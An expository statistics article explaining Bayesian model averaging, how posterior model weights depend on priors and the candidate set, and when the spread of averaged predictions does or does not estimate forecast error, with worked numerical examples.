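# Bayesian model averaging and the spread of predictions as a measure of model uncertainty

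## How a set of models is weighted and averaged

A statistical model is a formula that assigns probabilities to data and contains unknown numbers, called parameters, that an analyst estimates. A regression of crime rates on the length of prison terms is one model, and adding unemployment to it gives another. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines forecasts when several models could plausibly have produced the data. The analyst gives each model a probability, updates the probabilities with Bayes's theorem, and averages the models' forecasts, weighting each by its model's updated probability. Kaplan (2021), in *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, lists uses in economics, political science, genetics and weather forecasting.

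People who use Bayesian model averaging often treat the disagreement among the averaged models' predictions as an estimate of how wrong the forecast may be because the model is wrong. That estimate depends heavily on the weights, since a model with almost no weight usually adds little to the measured disagreement, however sensible the model is.

### One model, chosen and then believed

BMA grew out of dissatisfaction with how analysts handle uncertainty about a model's structure. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, separates a model's structure (which variables go in, what shape the curve has, how the errors behave) from its parameters. Analysts routinely report their uncertainty about the parameters, but they tend to search the data for a single best structure and then proceed as if they had known from the start that it was correct. The final intervals don't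 account for this search and are often too narrow.

Choosing variables and then testing them on the same data can make random noise look significant. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, showed this by repeating an experiment by the statistician David Freedman. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated the last column as the outcome, and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept the 21 variables that looked at least weakly related to the outcome and ran the regression again. Of those 21, 14 were now significant at the 5% level, and the regression as a whole had a P-value of 0.00001, which would mislead a reader who saw only the second regression.

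With real data, several defensible models can give different answers. Raftery's example is the economist Isaac Ehrlich's study of crime in 47 US states in 1960, which had 15 candidate predictors and so 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 possible regressions. Raftery compared six models, four from standard selection methods and two from Ehrlich's own theory. In all six, a higher probability of imprisonment went with less crime, but a 10% rise in that probability went with a fall in crime of about 2% in one model and 4.5% in another. The P-value for the average time served in prison ranged from 0.009 to 0.133, and one model didn't include that variable. A margin of error calculated from only one of the six models leaves out these differences.

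In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, Leamer traces his interest in such questions to graduate school at Michigan between 1967 and 1970, where the economics faculty built a macroeconomic model in the basement and taught a theory of model building on the top floor that had little to do with it. Steel (2017) notes in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that Leamer's book *Specification Searches* (1978) already described BMA. One ingredient, the Bayes factor, goes back to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in 1935. For years the calculation was practical only for small problems. Faster computers and simulation methods removed much of that obstacle in the 1990s, when Draper, David Madigan, Adrian Raftery and others worked out how to apply BMA to large sets of regressions. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) gathered the methods, examples and software into a tutorial, *Bayesian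 model averaging*, that is still a common starting point.

### From prior probabilities to weights

The analyst first chooses a set of candidate models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ and gives each a prior probability $p(M_k)$ above zero, with the probabilities summing to one. Any model outside the set has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the data. Draper observes that picking one structure and treating it as correct amounts to giving that structure a prior probability of one.

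In practice, the set cannot contain every possible model. Draper gives the example of a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. A completely general model of such a sequence has 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 free parameters, far too many to estimate from ten observations. Analysts therefore have to leave out nearly all conceivable models and choose which few to include.

Each model also needs a prior on its own parameters, $p(\theta_k \mid M_k)$, which states before the data what values they are likely to take. With it the analyst can compute the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gave to the observed data $D$, averaged over that prior:

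$$p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k .$$

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, $B_{jk} = p(D \mid M_j)/p(D \mid M_k)$. Multiplying the prior odds of two models by their Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Doing this for the whole set at once gives each model's posterior weight:

$$w_k = p(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} p(D \mid M_l)\, p(M_l)} .$$

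Suppose three models, A, B and C, have equal priors of one third. Marginal likelihoods are tiny, so analysts work with their logarithms, which here are −50, −50.5 and −52.

| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Marginal likelihood relative to A | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 1 | 0.574 |
| B | −50.5 | 0.607 | 0.348 |
| C | −52 | 0.135 | 0.078 |

The third column is the exponential of the difference from A. Dividing each entry by the column's total, 1.742, gives the weights. The Bayes factor for A over B is about 1.6, which is "not worth more than a bare mention" on a scale that Jeffreys proposed. The factor for A over C is 7.4, which Jeffreys counted as positive but not strong evidence.

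The forecast for a future observation $\tilde y$ is then the average of the models' predictive distributions, that is, of the probabilities each model gives to $\tilde y$ after the analyst has fitted it to the data:

$$p(\tilde y \mid D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p(\tilde y \mid M_k, D) .$$

If A puts the chance of a recession next year at 20%, B at 50% and C at 90%, the averaged forecast is 0.574 × 20% + 0.348 × 50% + 0.078 × 90%, or about 36%. For a numerical quantity such as a price, the weighted average of the models' means is the best single guess when errors are penalized by their square. *Model Uncertainty* (Clyde and George, 2004) presents this result alongside another, that choosing the model with the largest weight is best when the only goal is to identify the right model, which is rarely the case in forecasting. The variance of the averaged distribution has two parts, one from the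 models' own variances and one from their disagreement. People read the second part as model uncertainty.

### What a weight of 0.574 means

Clyde and George describe the data as the outcome of three draws: a model from the candidate set, then that model's parameters from their prior, then the data. The weight of model A is the probability that A was the model drawn, given that one model in the set is true. Kaplan attaches the same condition to the formula. A problem is called M-closed when the true process is in the set and M-open when it is not. Clyde and George remark that many practitioners think their problems are M-open.

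Two changes to the example show how much the weights depend on the condition. Subtracting 1,000 from all three log marginal likelihoods makes the data vastly less probable under every model, but the weights are still 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, because the formula uses only differences. Adding a fourth model to the original three, with a log marginal likelihood of −45 and the same prior as the others, lowers A's weight from 0.574 to 0.007, though A fits exactly as well as before. A weight close to one is therefore evidence that a model does better than the others in the set, but the analyst has to check separately whether it describes the world well.

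The marginal likelihood can be interpreted without assuming that any of the models is true. Suppose the observations arrive one at a time and the model forecasts each from those before it. The marginal likelihood is exactly the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the observed outcomes. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the model's log scores, where a log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the outcome, and higher is better. Raftery, drawing on earlier work with Robert Kass, uses this to describe the Bayes factor as a tool for picking the model that will predict better on average. On this view, A forecast the whole data set better than B by half a log unit and better than C by two, whether or not any of them is true. The weights still have the form of probabilities that each model is true, however, so a forecaster who rejects the assumption that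 one of them is true needs another justification for using the weights.

### Why flexible models pay a price

A model with more parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler one nested inside it, so comparing models by best fit would never favour the simpler one. The marginal likelihood avoids this because it averages the likelihood over the prior, so the best-fitting parameter value is only one of many that contribute.

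In a coin-toss example, one model holds that the coin is fair, and the other lets the chance of heads be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. After a particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads, the fair-coin model gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,024. The flexible model gives the same probability at its best-fitting value, one half, but only 1/2,772 when averaged over its prior, because it also spreads probability over sequences with eight, nine or ten heads, which did not occur. The Bayes factor is 2.7 in favour of the fair coin. If nine heads had come up, it would have been 9 in favour of the flexible model. Each model's probabilities must sum to one across all possible data sets, so a model that can accommodate many of them has less probability available for each.

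For most models nobody can do the integral exactly. The common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Raftery derives it by expanding the logarithm of likelihood times prior around its peak, where with plenty of data nearly all of the integral comes from, and treating the peak as a bell curve whose integral has a known formula. Dropping the terms that do not grow with the number of observations $n$ leaves

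$$\log p(D \mid M_k) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta_k, M_k) - \frac{d_k}{2}\log n ,$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ is the best-fitting parameter value and $d_k$ the number of parameters. BIC is −2 times the right-hand side, so the weights become

$$w_k \approx \frac{p(M_k)\, e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_k/2}}{\sum_l p(M_l)\, e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_l/2}} .$$

Each extra parameter divides a model's weight by the square root of $n$, before accounting for any improvement in fit. This factor is 10 with 100 observations and 100 with 10,000. In large samples, the penalty can reverse the conclusion of an ordinary significance test. Raftery gives the example of a table of fathers' and sons' occupations for 113,556 people in 16 countries. A test gave a P-value of about 10<sup>−120</sup> against the hypothesis that the countries share a common pattern of mobility, but BIC favoured that hypothesis over the unrestricted alternative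 by 36 points, or odds of tens of millions to one.

The BIC approximation is appealing largely because it requires no explicit prior on the parameters, but it implies one. In general, the error in the approximated log marginal likelihood does not shrink as data accumulate. Raftery shows that it does shrink for one particular prior, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting value with about as much information as a single observation. Using BIC weights therefore amounts to using that prior. Clyde and George warn that it is unclear what $n$ should be in data with groups or repeated measurements, and that the formula is inappropriate when the number of parameters grows with the sample size.

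### The width of a prior can decide the weights

In the example with models A, B and C, the analyst might make the prior on one of A's coefficients ten times wider to be cautious. The data had already confined that coefficient to a narrow range. Within that range the wider prior is about ten times lower, because it spreads the same total over ten times the distance. A's marginal likelihood therefore falls about tenfold, from −50 to −52.3 on the log scale, and the weights of A, B and C change from 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078 to about 0.12, 0.72 and 0.16. The averaged chance of recession rises from 36% to 53%, even though there are no new data and A's own estimates and forecasts are practically the same as before.

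The effect can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose a measurement of an unknown quantity, with an error of standard deviation 1, gives 3. One model holds that the quantity is zero. The other gives it a bell-curve prior centred on zero with standard deviation $s$. At $s = 10$ the Bayes factor is 8.6 against zero, about what one would expect from a reading three standard errors away. At $s = 100$ it is 1.1 in favour of zero, and at $s = 1{,}000$ it is 11 in favour. Over the same range, the second model's estimate of the quantity moves only from 2.97 to 3.00. Statisticians call this the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. A very wide prior, the usual "uninformative" choice in estimation, therefore strongly favours the simpler model when models are weighted.

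The statistician Andrew Gelman's main objection to Bayesian model averaging is that the weights depend heavily on the width of the priors. In *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011), he points out that a model with a very wide normal prior gets a weight proportional to one over the prior's width. Changing the width from a hundred to a million therefore changes the weight greatly, though the choice affects nothing inside the model and the data cannot test it. When a commenter suggested that badly fitting models would receive little weight anyway, Gelman replied that such a model can end up with a high posterior probability if the priors do not fit together. Raftery notes that a prior's share in an estimate within one model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but Steel, citing work from 1995 and 2001, reports that the weights remain sensitive to the prior as the sample grows. The tenfold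 factor in the example would still be tenfold with a million observations, although a large enough gap in fit between the models could make it irrelevant.

Nobody in this literature disputes the arithmetic. The replies differ over what to do about it.

One way to keep arbitrary constants out of Bayes factors is to require priors that are proper, meaning that they add up to one, and comparable across models. A flat prior over the whole number line has no finite total, so an analyst can multiply it by any constant, and that constant carries into the Bayes factor. Simpson, writing in 2017 about a paper with Gelman and Michael Betancourt, explains the requirement through simulation. An analyst can simulate a model's predictions before seeing the data by drawing a parameter value from the prior, then drawing data given that value. The marginal likelihood is the density of such simulated data at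 the observed data. It is impossible to draw a value from a flat prior over the whole number line. A proper prior that is carelessly wide sometimes yields absurd parameter values, which also count against the model.

For regression, the most popular way to make priors comparable is the g-prior of the economist Arnold Zellner, which sets the spread of all coefficients in all models with a single number $g$. It yields a simple formula for the Bayes factor of a model with $p$ predictors against one with none:

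$$B = \frac{(1+g)^{(n-p-1)/2}}{\left(1+g\,(1-R^2)\right)^{(n-1)/2}},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance the model explains. That reduces the problem to choosing $g$ without solving it. Clyde and George recount that the early defaults kept $g$ at or below 10,000 to stay clear of the paradox, and that simulations gradually showed no fixed choice to work well everywhere. Many statisticians now put a prior on $g$ itself or estimate it from the data. Others spend part of the data on turning a flat prior into a proper one and compute the Bayes factor on the rest. The answer then depends on which part they spend, so they average over all the possible choices, and the averaged factors no longer multiply consistently when there are more than two models.

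Another approach replaces the marginal likelihood with a product of leave-one-out forecasts. Each model is fitted to all the observations but one, and the probability it gives to the omitted observation is recorded. This is repeated for every observation, and the probabilities are multiplied. Because each forecast uses nearly all the data, the width of a wide prior has little effect. Weights based on this product are called pseudo-BMA weights. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) uses them, along with a version stabilised by resampling, to average models of rare joint extremes. Simpson recommends a related method, stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best on data the models were not fitted to. Such weights are no longer the probability that a model is true, but many forecasters will not need that interpretation.

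In 2011, Gelman preferred to avoid separate models where possible and build one larger model with a continuous parameter connecting them. Draper gives an early example from 1962, when George Box and George Tiao reanalysed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights. They used a family of symmetric error distributions that included the bell curve, with a parameter that varied across the family, instead of weighing the bell curve against some other distribution. This works when the candidate models are closely related, but it is harder to see how to do it for two economic theories that share no equations.

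### When the set runs to thousands of models

An analyst can compute everything with three models, but 15 optional predictors produce 32,768 models and 40 produce about a trillion. The prior over models also needs care at that scale. Giving every subset equal probability favors mid-sized models, because 39% of the subsets of 15 predictors contain exactly seven or eight of them and fewer than 1% contain two or fewer. The usual correction is to set the probability that any one predictor belongs in the model, and to lower it when few are likely to matter.

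Full enumeration, where possible, is still the standard for judging all other methods, according to *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* (2026). Where it is not possible, a common method is Occam's window, which Madigan and Raftery introduced in 1994. The analyst drops every model whose posterior probability is more than, say, 20 times smaller than the best model's. The analyst can also drop any model that has a simpler version, with some terms removed, that the data support better. With equal priors, a ratio of 20 corresponds to a gap of 3.0 in log marginal likelihood, so C, two units behind A, would be kept. If C were B with an extra variable, the optional second step would remove it, and the weights of A and B would rise to 0.62 and 0.38. *Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty* (2026) shows that the distance between the original and trimmed distributions equals the weight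 of the dropped models, here 0.078, and that no event's posterior probability can change by more than that.

The alternative to pruning is a random walk through the models. In Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition, or MC<sup>3</sup>, the computer starts from one model and proposes a neighbour with one variable more or one fewer. It always moves if the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the neighbour's posterior probability to the current model's. In the long run it visits models in proportion to their weights. Because it sometimes moves to a less probable model, it can leave a cluster of good models and find another. In a large space it may visit most models only once, so Clyde and George advise computing the marginal likelihoods of the visited models and rescaling those instead of counting visits. *Model Uncertainty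 under Non-Gaussian Errors* (2026) still describes this kind of search as the usual practice.

*Online Bayesian Model Averaging with Joint Uncertainty Quantification* (Ghosh and Tan, September 2026) applies model averaging to data that keep arriving. Its real-data example forecasts whether a student on a learning platform will answer the next question correctly. For each candidate regression, the method keeps only the current coefficients, a running log-likelihood and a matrix describing how sharply the likelihood peaks. When a new batch of data arrives, it updates these three, recomputes the BIC weights and discards the batch. In simulations with 15 predictors and 2,000 observations, the results stayed close to those of a full recalculation, with much less computation. Ghosh and Tan scored all 32,768 regressions on the first 100 simulated observations and kept only the best 5,000, so a regression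 that did poorly on those 100 could not be added later, even if it fit the remaining 1,900 well. On the platform's data, the three best models had weights of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.10, so selecting only the best one would have discarded 80% of the posterior probability.

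## How variance across models becomes an estimate of error

Suppose that models A, B and C, with weights of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, also forecast next year's price of some commodity. A predicts a mean of 100, B 110 and C 130, each with a standard deviation of 5, and so a variance of 25. The averaged forecast has a mean of 105.8 and a variance of 96, nearly four times the variance of any single model, because the models' means differ. The law of total variance separates the variance due to these differences from the variance within each model.

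### The within part and the between part

Write $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ for the mean and variance that model $k$ gives to the future observation $\tilde y$, and $\bar\mu = \sum_k w_k \mu_k$ for the averaged mean. If model $k$ produces the observation, its distance from the averaged mean is

$$\tilde y - \bar\mu = (\tilde y - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2(\tilde y - \mu_k)(\mu_k - \bar\mu)$. Now average over the outcomes model $k$ allows. The first square becomes $\sigma_k^2$, the second is a constant, and the cross term vanishes because $\tilde y - \mu_k$ averages to zero. Averaging over the models with their weights gives

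$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid D) = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first sum is the within-model variance, here 25, and the second is the between-model variance, or spread, here 71. Hoeting and colleagues give the same formula in their tutorial, and Draper applied it to oil price forecasts and to the space shuttle Challenger. For classifiers, researchers often split entropy instead of variance, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that both splits are forms of one law.

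| Model | Weight | Distance from averaged mean | Squared distance | Contribution to spread | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.574 | −5.8 | 33.8 | 19.4 | 27% |
| B | 0.348 | +4.2 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 9% |
| C | 0.078 | +24.2 | 585.0 | 45.5 | 64% |

Model C has 8% of the weight but supplies 64% of the spread, because its prediction is far from the average and the formula squares that distance. The spread therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst keeps C. If the optional second step of Occam's window removed C, the spread would fall from 71 to 23.5 and the total variance from 96 to 48.5, although no event's probability would change by more than 0.078.

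An equivalent formula for the spread makes the role of the weights plainer:

$$\sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 = \sum_{j<k} w_j w_k (\mu_j - \mu_k)^2 .$$

Each pair of models contributes to the spread the squared gap between their predictions, multiplied by both weights. When one model's weight approaches one, every product of two weights approaches zero, so the spread does too unless the gaps are enormous. The fourth model from the earlier example, D, has a log marginal likelihood of −45, which gives it a weight of 0.988. If D predicts 104, the spread falls from 71 to 0.86, even though A, B and C still predict 100, 110 and 130.

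The analyst's choice of candidates can shrink the spread too. Suppose the analyst adds ten minor variants of A, all fitting and predicting just as A does, and gives all twelve models equal prior probability. A and its variants together now hold 93% of the weight, and the spread is 16 instead of 71. The data and the range of predictions are the same, but A's prediction is now counted eleven times. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, find that the relative size of the variance's parts depends on how many models are on the list, how close together they are, the prior on models, and the priors on parameters. They recommend a list whose members are close enough to be plausible and far enough apart for the data to distinguish them. That is sensible, but it means the analyst partly determines the spread.

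The same paper interprets the two parts. A small spread means that the choice of model matters little, and a large one means that it matters. If the within part is also small, the paper concludes that all the models with high posterior probability are good. But a small within part shows only that the models give narrow forecasts, and a narrow forecast can be wrong. A, B and C each have a standard deviation of 5, so they would all count as good, though no price can be close to both A's 100 and C's 130.

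### Noise, parameters and models

The within part has two sources of its own. Even someone who knew the right model and its exact parameter values could not predict the price perfectly, because of noise. In addition, the analyst has only estimated the parameters. Applying the law of total variance again, inside each model, gives three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid D) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{Var}\big[E(\tilde y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\big]}_{\text{parameters}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{models}} ,$$

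where the outer mean and variance in the first two sums run over the parameter values that remain plausible after the data. Say that 20 of the 25 is noise and 5 comes from the parameters. The price forecast then has parts of 20, 5 and 71.

More data affect the parts of the variance differently. Chaudhuri and colleagues work through the simplest case, a normal distribution with known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean whose prior has variance $\tau^2$. After $n$ observations the parameter part is $\sigma^2\tau^2/(\sigma^2 + n\tau^2)$, which is close to $\sigma^2/n$ for large $n$. A hundred times as many observations would cut the parameter part from 5 to about 0.05 and leave the noise part at 20. The models' part has no such formula because it depends on how the data change the weights.

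Authors also differ in what they count as model uncertainty. Xiao (2026), in *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression*, averages regressions built from several local linear rules, where each combination of rules switched on or off is a separate model. Xiao simulates draws of the coefficients and labels the variance of the predictions across all those draws "model uncertainty". As Xiao notes, this variance mixes disagreement between rule combinations with uncertainty about the coefficients inside each. On the price forecast, this method would give 76 for model uncertainty and 20 for the rest, where the usual two-part split gives 71 and 25. A reader comparing "model uncertainty" across two papers has to check which quantity each one reports.

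The split can also depend on the order in which the analyst takes the sources of uncertainty. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the total and the noise part are the same in every order, but the other parts can change. In one of their examples, a count depends on an unknown number of trials, which depends on an unknown rate. The rate gets a share of the variance if the analyst splits by the rate first, but none if the analyst splits by the number of trials first, because the rate adds no information once the number of trials is known.

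The difference can be extreme when few models hold the weight. Suppose two models have a weight of one half each. One is a straight-line regression without unemployment and predicts 100. The other is a curved regression with unemployment and predicts 140. The spread, measured as a variance, is 400. An analyst who splits by variable first attributes all 400 to the variable and none to the shape of the curve, because knowing whether a model includes unemployment identifies the model. Splitting by shape first gives the opposite answer, and the data cannot show which order is right. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest dropping model features that contribute less than a chosen percentage of the variance, but concede that they have no fully formal way of setting the percentage. Here, their rule would drop either the shape or the variable, depending on the order.

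For model averaging itself, they consider the model first and then its parameters. The reverse order is possible in principle, but they call it statistically inappropriate. A coefficient on unemployment has no meaning until the analyst knows that the model includes unemployment.

### When the spread equals the expected error

So far the spread is a description of disagreement. It becomes an estimate of error through a short argument. Let $M$ be the model that produced the data, and assume that it is one of the candidates. Nobody knows which one, but the posterior weight $w_k$ is the probability that it is model $k$. The averaged mean misses the true model's mean by $\mu_M - \bar\mu$, so the expected squared error, given the data, is

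$$E\big[(\mu_M - \bar\mu)^2 \mid D\big] = \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 ,$$

which is the between-model variance exactly. No approximation enters, and the models need not be linear or have bell-shaped errors.

For any forecast $a$ other than $\bar\mu$, the expected squared error is the spread plus $(a - \bar\mu)^2$. Forecasting 100 because A has the largest weight would raise the expected squared error from 71 to 105. If the target is the price rather than the true model's mean, the forecaster adds the within part to 71 and gets 96. If the target is the true model's mean at its true parameter values, the forecaster adds only the parameter part to 71 and gets 76.

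The 71 is an average of the squared error over the possible true models. The squared error is 34 if A is true, 18 if B is true, and 585 if C is true, so the forecaster's error is usually smaller than the spread suggests and occasionally much larger.

The argument assumes that one of the candidate models is true and that the weights are the right probabilities. In a computer experiment, both assumptions can hold by construction. The experimenter draws a model from the prior, draws its parameters from their prior, generates data, computes the weights and the spread, and repeats this many times. The average squared error and the average spread will then agree. With actual market prices, neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, so the two averages may differ.

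Even with the true model in the set, the spread generally doesn't equal the expected squared error if the weights are wrong. If the chances of A, B and C were really 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected squared error of the 105.8 forecast would be about 304, more than four times the reported spread. The spread may also barely change when an arbitrary choice of prior shifts the forecast. When the analyst in the earlier example made the prior on one of A's coefficients ten times wider, the weights moved to 0.12, 0.72 and 0.16. The averaged price rose from 105.8 to 112.0, but the spread rose only from 71 to 72.

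Published descriptions often claim more than the argument supports. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling* (2026) averages several surrogate models, which are fast statistical approximations of a slow computer simulation. It describes the between-model variance as accounting for model misspecification because that variance captures the uncertainty in choosing an architecture. But a misspecified model is one that differs from the process that made the data, and the derivation above assumes that some model on the list matches that process. The spread measures uncertainty about which listed architecture to use. If every architecture on the list is wrong, the assumption is false and the equality no longer holds.

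### The squared error for any actual value

A second identity does without both premises. It holds for any actual value $t$, whatever process produced it, and for any weights that sum to one:

$$(\bar\mu - t)^2 = \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - t)^2 - \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The squared error of the average is the weighted average of the models' squared errors, minus the spread. The proof uses the same step as the law of total variance. We write $\mu_k - t$ as $(\mu_k - \bar\mu) + (\bar\mu - t)$, square it, and average with the weights. The cross term vanishes because the weighted distances from the weighted mean sum to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line. The result comes from Krogh and Vedelsby's work on averaging neural networks, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). They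 described each weight as their belief in that network and called the spread the ensemble's "ambiguity".

Suppose the price turns out to be 120. The squared errors of A, B and C are 400, 100 and 100, and their weighted average is 272. Subtracting the spread of 71 leaves 201, the squared error of the averaged prediction, 105.8. If the price is instead 105, the squared errors are 25, 25 and 625, their weighted average is 71.6, and subtracting 71 leaves 0.7. The spread is the same in both cases because it does not depend on $t$. A forecaster who used it as an estimate of the squared error would have greatly underestimated the error in the first case and greatly overestimated it in the second.

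The minus sign on the spread in this formula is consistent with the earlier argument that the spread equals the error. If the true model is a candidate and $t$ is its mean, the weighted average of the models' squared errors has an expected value of exactly twice the spread, here 142, and subtracting the spread of 71 leaves 71. Without that premise, the models' average squared error need not be twice the spread, and the squared error of the averaged prediction can be anything from zero upwards.

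The squared error of the average prediction is never negative, so the weighted average of the models' squared errors is still at least as large as the spread, whatever the actual value is. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a large spread therefore proves that the models are wrong on average, but a small spread doesn't prove that they are right. The bound applies to the models' errors, not to the error of their average prediction. If the actual price is 105, the weighted average of the models' squared errors is 71.6, barely above the minimum, and the average prediction is nearly perfect.

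People who combine forecasts tend to welcome the spread for this reason. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to averaged forecasts by AI models of yes-or-no questions, where the outcome $t$ is 1 or 0. The spread of the forecasts equals the amount by which the average forecast's squared error is lower than the models' average squared error. In the recession example, the models' chances of 20%, 50% and 90% average to 36%. If the recession comes, the average forecast's squared error is 0.411, and the models' average squared error is 0.455. If it doesn't come, the figures are 0.129 and 0.173. The difference is 0.044 in both cases, which is the spread of the probabilities.

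For yes-or-no questions, the averaged forecast also reveals little about how much the models disagree. The variance of such an outcome is $p(1-p)$, so a 36% chance gives a variance of 0.23 whatever the individual forecasts were. With A, B and C, 0.186 of this is variance within models and 0.044 is variance between them. If all three had given 36%, the full 0.23 would be within models, and the published forecast would be the same. A forecaster who wants readers to know that the models disagree must report the spread separately.

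The identity needs squared error and an ordinary weighted average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that it fails if the forecaster keeps squared error but combines the predictions in another way. For example, the weighted median of A, B and C is 100, since A holds more than half the weight. If the price is 120, the median's squared error is 400, which is worse than the models' average squared error of 272. The weighted mean can never do worse than that average. The identity has counterparts for other measures of error, including the log score, each with its own measure of disagreement.

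The spread does not depend on the outcome $t$, so it can be computed before $t$ is known, which makes it attractive as a warning. But the identity also requires the models' own errors, which can be measured only against actual outcomes. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 points from a square wave, withholding some points from each network, and measured each network's error on the points it had not seen. They computed the spread on fresh inputs, for which they did not need the correct answers. They then used the spread only as a correction, subtracting it from the networks' average error. The result agreed well with the measured error of the combined prediction, averaged over 12 runs.

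### A bias that all the models share

Adding the same number to every model's prediction moves each $\mu_k$ and the averaged mean by that number, so the spread does not change. Suppose a new tax, which none of the models includes, pushes the price up to 155.8, which is 50 above the averaged mean. The averaged mean then has a squared error of 2,500, and the models have an average squared error of 2,571, so the difference is still 71, the variance of the models' predictions.

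Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Model averaging in ecology*, describe the problem in terms of repeated data sets. A model's bias is the systematic error that would remain if ecologists collected a new data set from the same system and fitted the model again. Its variance is how much its predictions would move from one data set to the next. The expected squared error of a weighted average is then

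$$\Big(\sum_k w_k b_k\Big)^2 + \sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k\, \rho_{jk}\, s_j s_k ,$$

where $b_k$ is model $k$'s bias, $s_k$ the standard deviation of its prediction over data sets, and $\rho_{jk}$ the correlation between two models' predictions. Averaging can shrink the double sum when the models' predictions are not strongly correlated. It removes bias only when some models err upwards and others downwards.

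Suppose two models each have half the weight, and ignore their individual variances. If one is 10 too high and the other 10 too low, the spread is 100 and the average is exactly right. If both are 10 too low, the spread is zero and the average has a squared error of 100. Of these two cases, the one with the larger spread has the more accurate average.

Candidate models can easily share a bias, because they usually learn from the same data, leave out the same unmeasured variables, and assume that the future will resemble the past in the same ways. Krogh and Vedelsby observed that networks with a strong common bias compute very similar functions, so they agree even on inputs far from the training data. The spread is then small where a warning would be most useful.

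Statisticians outside the Bayesian tradition have used a similar substitution. Dormann and colleagues discuss a formula that Buckland and others proposed in 1997 for the variance of an averaged prediction. For each model, it adds the variance of the prediction to the squared distance from the average and takes the square root. It then takes the weighted average of these roots and squares the result. With 5 for each model's own variance, it gives 51 for the price forecast, compared with 76 for the Bayesian formula, because it averages standard deviations rather than variances. Both formulas use a model's distance from the average in place of its distance from the truth. To do this, Buckland and colleagues had to assume explicitly that the average is unbiased. Dormann and colleagues object that this assumption cannot hold when all the models err in one direction, or when the weights are not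 quite right. They also report that the formula has worked well in simulations.

### Reading an interval off the mixture

Most users want an interval rather than a variance. The quick method is to treat the forecast as a normal distribution with the averaged mean and the total variance. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of 105.8, from 89.7 to 121.9.

But the averaged forecast is a mixture of three bell curves rather than a single one, with a large hump near 100 that has a shoulder towards 110, and a separate low peak near 130. To get an interval from it, a computer picks a model at random according to the weights, picks parameter values from that model's posterior distribution, and draws a price. It repeats this 10,000 times, sorts the prices, and takes roughly the 500th and the 9,500th. For A, B and C the interval is 93.2 to 128.2.

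The bell-curve interval holds 91% of the mixture's probability, close to the intended 90%, but it is too low. Nearly 8% of the probability lies above it and about 1% below, when each figure should be 5%. Someone who loses money only when the price is high would underestimate their risk by relying on this interval.

The bell curve fails more visibly when the models' predictions fall into two groups. In the example with predictions of 100 and 140, each with a weight of one half and a variance of 25, the averaged mean is 120 and the total variance is 425. A bell curve with that mean and variance gives the price a 37% chance of landing between 110 and 130, while the mixture gives it a 2% chance.

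| Method of forming a 90% interval | Interval | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with the mixture's mean and variance | 86.1 to 153.9 | 67.8 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles of the mixture | 93.6 to 146.4 | 52.8 |
| Most probable values of the mixture | 91.8 to 108.2 and 131.8 to 148.2 | 32.9 |

The bell-curve interval holds 99.7% of the probability instead of the intended 90%. The percentile interval holds 90% but includes the middle range, where there is almost no probability. Only the pair of intervals shows that the models together put the price near 100 or near 140, and almost certainly not near the averaged mean of 120.

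Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that an interval built from the variance relies on the forecast being roughly normal, while an interval simulated from the forecast relies only on the forecast's probabilities. Xiao accordingly reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the mixture, and leaves open the empirical question of whether the model-uncertainty part improves calibration.

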